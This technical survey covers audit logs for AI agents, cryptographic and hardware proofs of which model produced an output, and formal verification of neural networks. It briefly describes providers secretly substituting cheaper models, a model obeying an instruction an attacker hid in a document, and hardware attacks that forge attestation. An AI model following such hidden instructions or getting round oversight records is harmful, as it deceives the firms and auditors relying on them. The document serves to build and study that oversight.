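| Aegis | Its developers, as Nian and colleagues report | 8.3 ms per call (median), including the policy check | 48 attacks through tool calls; no reported tampering with the log | Blocked all 48 |
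| Agent Flight Recorder | Bindschaedler and colleagues | About 48 µs per event (median), against 20 µs for plain logging | Edits, deletions, reorderings and forked histories, at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events | Full system caught all |
| ATI | *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | About 174 µs for all checks on a request with one tool call | Changed fields, forged signatures, deletions from the end | Missed deletions from the end |

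The time for Aegis includes sending each call to a separate service and waiting for a decision, while the figures for AuditWeave and Agent Flight Recorder cover only writing the record. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds its checks into the operating system, reports 0.73 µs for adding a record to a hash chain. All of these delays are short compared with a model call, which Nian and colleagues put at 1 to 30 seconds. Agent Flight Recorder takes longer at the end of each batch of 100 events, about 30 ms including signing the checkpoint, but a firm could do this work in the background. Agent Flight Recorder's main tests used synthetic events, and only 38 events came from real agent runs.

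The tampering tests mostly gave the results expected from the mathematics. When Bindschaedler and colleagues used only the hash chain, it detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the last entry. Adding the Merkle tree made changes to the last entry detectable too, as long as the values fixed at the end of the batch survived. Forked histories, in which the firm shows different logs to different people, were detected only when the public checkpoints were used. Nakrani's test caught every deletion. Nakrani's explanation is that the next event's stored hash no longer matches, but this can't account for deletions of the final event, because no event follows it. Nakrani also excludes an attacker who recomputes the whole chain.

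Aegis's results measure how well it blocks attacks and provide little evidence about the integrity of its log. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but its developers chose them, so the result doesn't estimate how well it would block new ones. Even if the attacks were a random sample, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% (at 95% confidence). Aegis also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would trigger about 12 false alarms. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and would be stronger with independent replication.

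They also propose a scale for the integrity of a log:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the storage accepts additions but no deletions or reordering.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: digital signatures let a third party verify the entries without relying on the original system.

Aegis reaches level 3, but the scale has no level for checkpoints held by an outsider. Against a firm that has the signing key, a level 2 log with such checkpoints gives more protection than a level 3 log without them.

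### Draft formats at the IETF

Because each system has its own format, an auditor who works with several firms needs several tools. People have proposed common formats at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. All the proposals discussed here, including Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, are drafts that individuals submitted. They are not standards, and each version expires within six months.

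*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out the most detailed record format of these. The March 2026 version has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. The outcome can be "denied", so the format can record refusals. The model's name is optional, and tool arguments appear only as a hash. A log with only the mandatory fields would leave P-7 undecidable, because the recipient and attachment can't be read from the hash and no mandatory field identifies an approver.

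In the August 2026 version, Sharif also acknowledges that a log could conform fully to the earlier format without providing any evidence that a policy check had stopped an action, since the software could write every entry afterwards. The new version adds a mandatory field for whether the entry was written before, during or after the action, and requires entries for refused decisions to be written before the action. A false statement in this field would violate the format but leave the hash chain intact. An optional timestamp from an outside authority can show that the entry existed before the email left, if the timestamp is earlier than the gateway's delivery time.

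The other drafts differ mainly in who produces or keeps the record. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by shared identifiers. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries so that the agent cannot forge them. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026), an independent custodian keeps the records. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a data format for the conversation itself. The cited versions of the last three drafts expired between August and November 2026.

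### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

Tamper-evident logs conflict with laws that require deletion. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The record of the email contains the recipient's address, the manager's name and possibly customer data in the text. If the firm deletes the entry, the hash chain no longer verifies, and an auditor cannot distinguish a lawful deletion from tampering.

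One remedy is to log hashes instead of content. AuditWeave can store the hash of a document, and Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs. A plain hash does not always hide the data, though. A six-digit customer number has only a million possible values, so anyone with the log can hash them all and find the match. To prevent this, the harness can add a salt, a long random value, to the data before hashing. If the firm later destroys the salt and the data, nobody can test guesses against the hash.

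The auditor can no longer read the record, and can only check a copy that someone else supplies with the salt. Salts also make records harder to compare. If the authorisation server and the gateway use different salts, the attachment hashes that P-7 compares will differ even for the same file, so the auditor will need the file and both salts to check the rule.

Alternatively, the firm can store the content outside the log. Agent Flight Recorder does this by putting only a short record with a hash of the content into the chain. The firm can then delete the text of the email without breaking the chain. An auditor would still find the hash, but could not tell from the chain whether the firm deleted the text at a customer's request or to destroy incriminating evidence. The remaining metadata, such as the time and the tool's name, may still reveal something about a person.

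Deleting a file is also difficult if copies exist in backups. Firms can deal with this by encrypting the content and destroying the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the keys in two stages, using a standard key-derivation function called HKDF:

Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)

To disclose one email, the firm hands over only that event's key, kₜ,ᵢ. To erase the email, the firm must delete kₜ,ᵢ and also destroy or replace the batch key Kₜ, because anyone with Kₜ can recompute kₜ,ᵢ. It must also make sure that nobody can recompute Kₜ from the master secret. With batches of 100 events, the auditor would lose access to the other 99 as well, unless the firm first encrypted them under new keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction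 and on what the remaining metadata reveal.

Sharif's format handles deletion by replacing the entry with a tombstone, which keeps the entry's identifier, time and place in the chain. The next entry still contains the hash of the original text, so the tombstone has to keep that hash too, and the verifier has to accept that it doesn't match the tombstone's text. The tombstone shows an auditor that an entry existed, but not what it contained. The chain doesn't protect the tombstone's own text, so somebody could later change the stated reason for the deletion. The August version adds an optional fingerprint of the full content, which anyone who kept a complete copy could use to check that copy.

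Nian and colleagues leave open which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit. If the firm erases the recipient's address from every record, the log can no longer show that the email complied with P-7. The firm could ask an auditor to check compliance before the address is erased and sign the finding, but later readers of the log would have to trust that auditor.

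## Proving which model produced a logged output

The firm's log entry for the email names model version 3.1. The harness wrote that entry and probably copied the name from its own settings or from the company that hosts the model. A hash chain protects the entry against later changes, but the log would look the same if a different model had written the email.

According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, a provider can save money without the client noticing by switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision, skipping layers, cutting off a long context or returning a cached answer to a similar request. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds the case of an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user, and describes judging an output's origin from the output alone as unreliable. A signed receipt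 from the provider does not help much because, as Song points out, it comes from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

Which model produced the output can affect who is responsible. If the provider swapped the model, the firm tested and approved a different model from the one that processed the documents.

### How a proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights, the numbers a model learned in training, turns a particular prompt into a particular reply. The verifier neither sees the weights nor repeats the run. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

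y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, W the weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the provider did not choose. The seed matters because models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The proof takes these steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. It does this once for each model.
2. It rewrites the model as arithmetic on whole numbers. Each operation becomes an equation, called a constraint. One constraint might require a value in a layer to equal the sum of that layer's inputs multiplied by their weights.
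3. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to all the intermediate values.
4. It encodes these values as polynomials, so that a broken constraint makes two polynomials differ that should be equal. It then evaluates the polynomials at random points. A hash of the earlier commitments and messages determines the points, so the provider cannot pick convenient ones.
5. The verifier recomputes the random points and checks the evaluations against the commitments.

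The method relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. Sable draws the points for these checks from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so a false equation of degree 3 would pass one check with a probability of at most 3/2¹²⁴.

To keep the weights secret, the provider must also mask the values it reveals in the proof. Sable omits this masking. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

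### Why rounding and non-linear steps are expensive

Additions and multiplications translate directly into constraints, but rounding needs extra work. Suppose the model has to divide 1,234 by 256 and round the result, 4.82, to 5. The constraint is

1,234 + 128 = 256 × q + s

with the quotient q = 5 and the remainder s = 82. However, q = 4 and s = 338 also satisfy it, so a dishonest provider could choose the wrong quotient. The proof must show in addition that s lies between 0 and 255. It does so with a lookup, which proves that a value appears in a fixed table of permitted values.

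Non-linear functions also need lookups. Softmax uses exponentials to turn a model's internal scores into probabilities. Exponentials have no short exact form in whole-number arithmetic, so the prover looks them up in a table. Solberg's proof for a text of 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups.

Large numbers cause another difficulty. For speed, Sable calculates modulo a prime p of about 2³¹, so numbers wrap around at p, as hours do on a clock. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹. Wrapping could make a false equation true, so Sable has to prove a bound on the values at every step. Older systems used much larger primes, which avoid the problem but slow down the arithmetic.

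Rounding also changes which model the proof is about. Providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes and can give slightly different results on different runs. A proof needs one exact function, so the provider has to serve a whole-number version of the model. Solberg made such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was slightly lower than the original's, at 81.8% instead of 83.2%. However, the two versions had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, so a provider that served the original model could not use this method to prove many of its replies.

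### Proving times and proof sizes

In 2024, zkLLM could prove inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Qu, Sun and colleagues then worked on faster proofs for GPT-2, a small early language model, in *zkGPT*. In November 2026, Anthropic presented FlashProve, which handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. The table uses Solberg's comparison, with proof sizes for the two older systems from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

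| System | Model | Text covered | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | 183 kB (for the 7-billion version) | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | Not stated | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | About 101 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | 223 s | About 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
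| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | No |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token on this model than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the rule for when to stop, whereas by default a FlashProve proof checks only the most likely next token after the prompt and does not check random sampling.

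*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference, and judged the overhead orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. The newer systems have reduced the overhead, but it is still large. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 50 times as long as the same work in Solberg's own serving software, and about 90 times as long as in a faster engine. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a conventional system takes to read the prompt.

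The 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and one CPU core can verify it in 18.8 seconds. An agent may make hundreds of model calls in a day, so a firm might not want to prove them all. Because the whole-number model is deterministic, a provider that keeps the weights, prompt and seed could instead recompute a disputed run months later and prove only that one. The provider would need to have served that version of the model at the time, and the log would need to contain the commitment.

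At 134.8 MiB, the proof is also too large to send with every reply, although an auditor can handle it. One remedy is to generate a second, smaller proof that a verifier accepted the first. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a similar method to DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, by proving small pieces and merging them into a single proof of constant size. For Sable, Solberg has built only part of a layer for shrinking proofs.

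### Proving only a sample

Song's design lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point software. The provider commits to a record of the whole run and proves only randomly chosen parts of it, with a margin for rounding error. If half the computation is wrong, one random sample misses the fault with probability ½, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tries 2⁶⁴ times has at most a 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹ chance of ever avoiding detection.

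By the same calculation, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass at Song's default settings. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 across the three groups that Song samples from, and about 6.6 times the proving work. Even then, changing an email's recipient might take only a few tokens. Sampled proofs are therefore more useful to a client who suspects the provider of routinely using a cheaper model than to an auditor who has to explain one message.

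Sampling can be very fast. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider reveals only the values along certain paths through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, with a proof of about 3.4 MB. But some of the work does not shrink with the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, reports a run divided into 163 chunks, of which the prover proved five. Sealing the chunks and proving the five took 21 minutes, but computing the whole-number run beforehand took about 13.5 hours.

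### Hardware attestation

A different approach is to run the model on a processor that can sign a record of the software it runs. A trusted execution environment is a protected area where a program runs in encrypted memory that the machine's operating system cannot access. When software starts there, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this extends to the GPUs that run language models. A remote party checks one signed report for the CPU's software and another for the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both checks succeed.

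To tie a log entry to a model, the measured program must also hash the weights it loads and sign each reply with a key that exists only inside the protected area. An auditor can then trace the reply to the program and the weights, and the signature to the manufacturer.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety benchmarks. The test runs inside trusted hardware, so users can verify the result while the developer's model and any sensitive test data stay private. If the attested result includes a hash of the weights, the firm in the email case could also show that it deployed the same model that passed the test.

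The overhead is much lower than for a cryptographic proof, because the GPU runs the model once in ordinary arithmetic. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the overhead on Nvidia's H100 comes mainly from encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU and a delay each time the GPU starts a task. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on the newer H200, the overhead falls as the provider processes more requests together and inputs get longer.

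In return, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, this means trusting that the chip has no backdoors, its firmware has no exploitable flaws, the root keys stay secret, and the key service issues authentic certificates. The auditor must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine.

Two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that the security of protected hardware depends heavily on who can physically access it. Both use a small device inserted between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. TEE.fail infers secrets by observing these values. The researchers obtained signing keys this way and ran GPU work outside the protected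 area while still passing Nvidia's attestation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack is cheap and takes three minutes, but also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system kernel. A full fix requires changes to the processor's memory encryption hardware.

*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres resist such attacks better. This helps a client worried about a burglar or a dishonest tenant of the same cloud, but it helps an auditor investigating the data centre's operator much less, because the operator controls the guards. Attestation is more convincing when the machine's owner has no stake in the outcome.

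### Running the model again

An auditor who holds the weights can run the model again with the logged prompt, settings and seed, and compare the new reply with the logged one. An honest provider can fail this test. In *Seal, Then Sample*, four of 20 repeated GPU runs on fixed inputs produced replies that did not match the first run token for token.

*LLM-42* (2026) traces such differences to the order in which a GPU adds numbers. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding drops the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order can vary with the number of requests the server handles together. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, an error can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may then differ.

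Software developers are trying to remove the variation. The serving systems vLLM and SGLang have adopted methods that give the same result regardless of what other requests the server is handling. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens at normal speed, rechecks them by doing the additions in a fixed order, and goes back whenever the recheck gives a different token.

Other methods tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token with the predictions of a trusted reference copy that uses the same seed. This adds no work for the provider, because the reply itself is the evidence. A second version compares compressed fingerprints of activations, the values that pass between a model's layers. Using only two output tokens, it distinguished a model with weights reduced to 4 bits from the genuine one with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation. *TOPLOC* (2025) also fingerprints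 activations, but uses only the largest values. Checking a fingerprint is faster than generating the reply because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together.

The harness could store these fingerprints in its hash-chained log, so the provider could not replace them once a dispute began. But the verifier needs the weights, the seed and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. Song points out that the client of a closed model never has these, so only the provider, or an auditor it gives access to, could run the check.

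### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | What the verifier has to trust | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cryptographic proof | Roughly 40 to 90 times ordinary inference in recent systems | Cryptographic assumptions and the verification software | The committed weights give exactly this output under the stated whole-number function |
| Hardware attestation | One ordinary run plus the cost of encrypted transfers | The manufacturer, its firmware and whoever has physical access | The processor loaded this code, and the code reported these weights and this reply |
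| Re-running or comparing fingerprints | At most about one further run per check | The reference copy and the threshold for acceptable differences | The output is consistent with the stated model, within that threshold |

For an open model, re-running the model is usually the sensible first choice, since anyone with a suitable GPU can do it. Proofs are most useful when the weights are secret and the parties have no auditor they all trust. FlashProve addresses this situation.

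Every method compares the run with some reference, and the reference needs its own evidence. A commitment identifies a set of weights, but somebody has to record that the firm tested and approved them. A proof also does not establish when the computation happened. Song describes the claim as possession of a valid record of the computation, which a provider could produce afterwards. The time of the reply has to come from the log and its checkpoints.

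Even if the provider proves that model version 3.1, given the four documents and the firm's instructions, wrote the email, the model may have misread a document or obeyed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in one. *AMD SEV-SNP* makes the same point about attestation, which identifies the code that was loaded but does not show that the code is correct. The proof also does not show whether the email complied with P-7. The evidence for that is in the authorisation server and the mail gateway, where the model does not run.

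## The case for proving a model's properties before it is used

A log can show a breach only after it has happened, which is too late where an error can kill people. A flight recorder helps investigators explain a mid-air collision, but a regulator wants evidence before take-off that the aircraft's software will not cause one.

Testing provides some of this evidence. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) discusses a collision-avoidance system that earlier certification work had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The paper considers such testing insufficient for a neural network, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points. Even if the encounters were a random sample of real flights and the system passed them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about two in a million (at 95% confidence), and an attacker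 would look for the failures that the sample missed.

A proof covers every input in a stated set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found only one technique, neural network verification, that could establish whether any input in such a set changes a network's output. Verification produces a certificate rather than a test score, and someone other than the developer can check it before anyone relies on the network.

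### An input set, a network and a condition

A verification problem consists of a set C of inputs, a network and a condition on the network's output. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, express the condition as a function f that is negative exactly when the output breaks it. The verifier then has to decide whether

f* = min f(x), over all x in C,

is at least 0. An input in C with a negative f(x) is a counterexample. If no such input exists, the property holds.

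The condition has to be mathematically precise, which rules out the most obvious one for an image classifier, that it labels every image correctly. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that it is extremely difficult to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change its label, is easier to specify. Suppose a network classifies an image of a handwritten digit as a 7. Let C contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most δ, and let f(x) be the score for 7 minus the score for 1. If f is positive throughout C, and the same is true when 1 is replaced by each of the other eight digits, then changing each pixel by at most δ cannot alter the classification.

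Testing cannot cover every image in C. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so trying just the highest and lowest permitted value of each pixel would take 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, images. However, the proof shows only that the answer is stable, so if the original image was really a 1, the network gives the same wrong answer throughout C.

Bollig writes other properties in the same form. A lending network is fair in one sense if two applicants who differ only in sensitive features, such as gender, always get the same decision. This does not rule out indirect discrimination through other features, such as a postcode. Two networks are equivalent on a set of inputs if they always choose the same class for each input. A company can then safely replace the larger network with the smaller one.

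A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. An auditor can work with an incomplete verifier, which sometimes returns "unknown", but an unsound one may certify a dangerous network.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB, to replace the table. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. That network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict,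 and a weak or strong turn to the left or right). The system then issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Each network contains 300 ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verifier for such networks, and used it to check ten properties of an early ACAS Xu prototype. The table shows seven of these properties.

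| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another aircraft directly ahead, never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| The same for a second range of situations | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| With another aircraft near and approaching from the left, "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
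| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| With large vertical separation, never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not stated |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexamples had different causes. The 35 networks tended to repeat their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues considered acceptable, so the specification was too strict. The counterexample in the last row was a genuine disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had already revealed. The remedy was to retrain the network.

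Katz and colleagues also tested robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. Near the first input, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. The largest safe change therefore lies between these values, and further runs could narrow the range.

These results concern the advice and do not show whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle affect its answers.

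### Interval and linear bounds, worked by hand

A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show how verifiers work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At most one of the two ReLUs is above 0 for any given x, so y is the absolute value of x and its true maximum is 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x and can't both equal 1. In a deep network, this imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

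Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which is (z + 1)/2. Replacing each ReLU with its line gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, and the bound of 1 proves the property.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed this idea into a method called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is az, where a can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on an output, CROWN works backwards from it, replacing each ReLU with its upper line where its weight is positive and its lower line where its weight is negative. At the input, only a linear expression in x is left, and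 a simple formula gives its maximum over C. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to certify the robustness of an image.

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Suppose x now ranges from −1 to 2 and the verifier has to prove that y never falls below −0.5. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This gives ReLU(x) ≥ x and ReLU(−x) ≥ 0, so y ≥ x. Since x can be as low as −1, this bound fails to prove the property, even though the true minimum of y is 0. Setting a = ½ for both ReLUs gives y ≥ x/2 − x/2 = 0, which proves it.

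A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically. It uses gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes step by step in the direction that tightens the bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can also divide the problem into cases, such as by splitting the inputs in the first example at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Interval arithmetic can prove this bound on each half, although it failed on the whole range.

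Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, describe the general procedure, called branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the input of every ReLU. A ReLU whose input is always positive is active and passes it on unchanged. One whose input is never positive is inactive and returns 0. The rest are unstable.
2. Bound the output. If the bound proves the property, this case is finished.
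3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and create two cases, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
4. Repeat for each case, until every case has a proof or one of them yields a counterexample.

The procedure is complete for ReLU networks, because once every ReLU in a case is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact minimum. Splitting on one ReLU may also tighten the bounds enough to fix others. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest.

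The order of the splits matters because a poor early choice duplicates work in every later case. Davis and colleagues try several splits in advance and choose the one that makes the most progress. This let existing verifiers solve up to 57% more problems.

Verifiers also run ordinary attacks to look for counterexamples. Li and colleagues point out that any input an attack finds gives an upper bound on f*, while the linear method gives a lower bound. The search can stop as soon as the upper bound is negative or the lower bound is at least 0.

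### Encodings for general-purpose solvers

Another way to verify a network is to translate it into a form that existing solvers accept. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that satisfy a formula combining logic with arithmetic. Each ReLU, with input z and output r, becomes an either/or statement:

(z ≤ 0 and r = 0) or (z > 0 and r = z)

To check the first example, the verifier adds −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5, the opposite of the desired property, to the formula. Each of the two ReLUs can be active or inactive, which gives four combinations. The output y is x if only the first is active, −x if only the second is active, and 0 if neither is. They cannot both be active, because x and −x cannot both be positive. None of the combinations allows y > 1.5, so the formula has no solution and the property holds.

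A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex therefore postpones choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It lets ReLU outputs be temporarily inconsistent with their inputs, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu tests, the reported depth of nested splits never exceeded 69.

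Mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation technique in which some variables must be whole numbers, uses a switch b that must be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that looks like this for a ReLU with input between −1 and 1:

z = r − s, r ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, r ≤ 1 − b, s ≤ b

If b = 0, then s = 0 and r = z, so the ReLU is active. If b = 1, then r = 0 and the ReLU is inactive. The solver finds that the exact maximum of y under these constraints is 1.

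Such solvers usually begin by letting b take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. The constraints then give r = z + s ≤ z + b and r ≤ 1 − b. Adding these gives 2r ≤ z + 1, or r ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is the upper line that CROWN uses. Tight bounds from one method therefore help the other. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

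### Why exact verification is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone given the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes". The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves all instances of any of them quickly. For ReLU networks, the problem is whether C contains an input that violates the property.

A suitable hint is a list of which ReLUs are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and known methods can quickly find a violating input if one exists. Sälzer and Lange used this argument to repair an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, who had proposed the violating input itself as the hint without showing that it is always short enough to write down.

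To show that the problem is among the hardest in NP, both papers translate a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" becomes 1 − C.
2. Each clause with terms p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
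3. The network adds up the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them are true.
4. An additional output for each input computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½. This is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 rules out values in between.

A verifier that could always decide quickly whether these outputs are possible could also solve 3-SAT quickly. The last step uses the network from the hand example, shifted by ½. Katz and colleagues used a different expression for this step, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it did not exclude the values in between.

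The difficulty remains even for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proved it for networks with one input and layers only four neurons wide. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) found that small, sparse weights do not remove the difficulty either, and concluded that practical verifiers need heuristics. These results concern the worst case, and Reluplex's proofs for ACAS Xu show that useful instances can be much easier. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between complete verifiers, whose search may take exponential time, and incomplete ones, which use faster approximations but sometimes reach no answer.

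### Certified training

Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds are enough to verify it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) builds on a training method by Leino and colleagues that uses Lipschitz bounds. If an output has a Lipschitz bound L, moving the input by a distance d changes that output by at most L × d. For a classifier, the relevant outputs are the margins between the highest score and each other class's score. If every margin is greater than L × ε, where L is the bound for that margin, no change of the input by up to ε can alter the classification.

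The certifier calculates L by multiplying the bounds for each layer. In the hand example, each of the two layers can stretch distances by at most √2, so L = √2 × √2 = 2. Since y = 0 at x = 0, y can be at most 2 when x is between −1 and 1. This bound is loose because y changes at a rate of at most 1, and the bound from interval arithmetic is equally loose.

Leino and colleagues estimate L during training and reward the network for keeping its margins large relative to L. This makes the finished network easier to certify, even with a crude bound. Other methods compute interval or linear bounds during training and penalise the network for the worst result those bounds allow.

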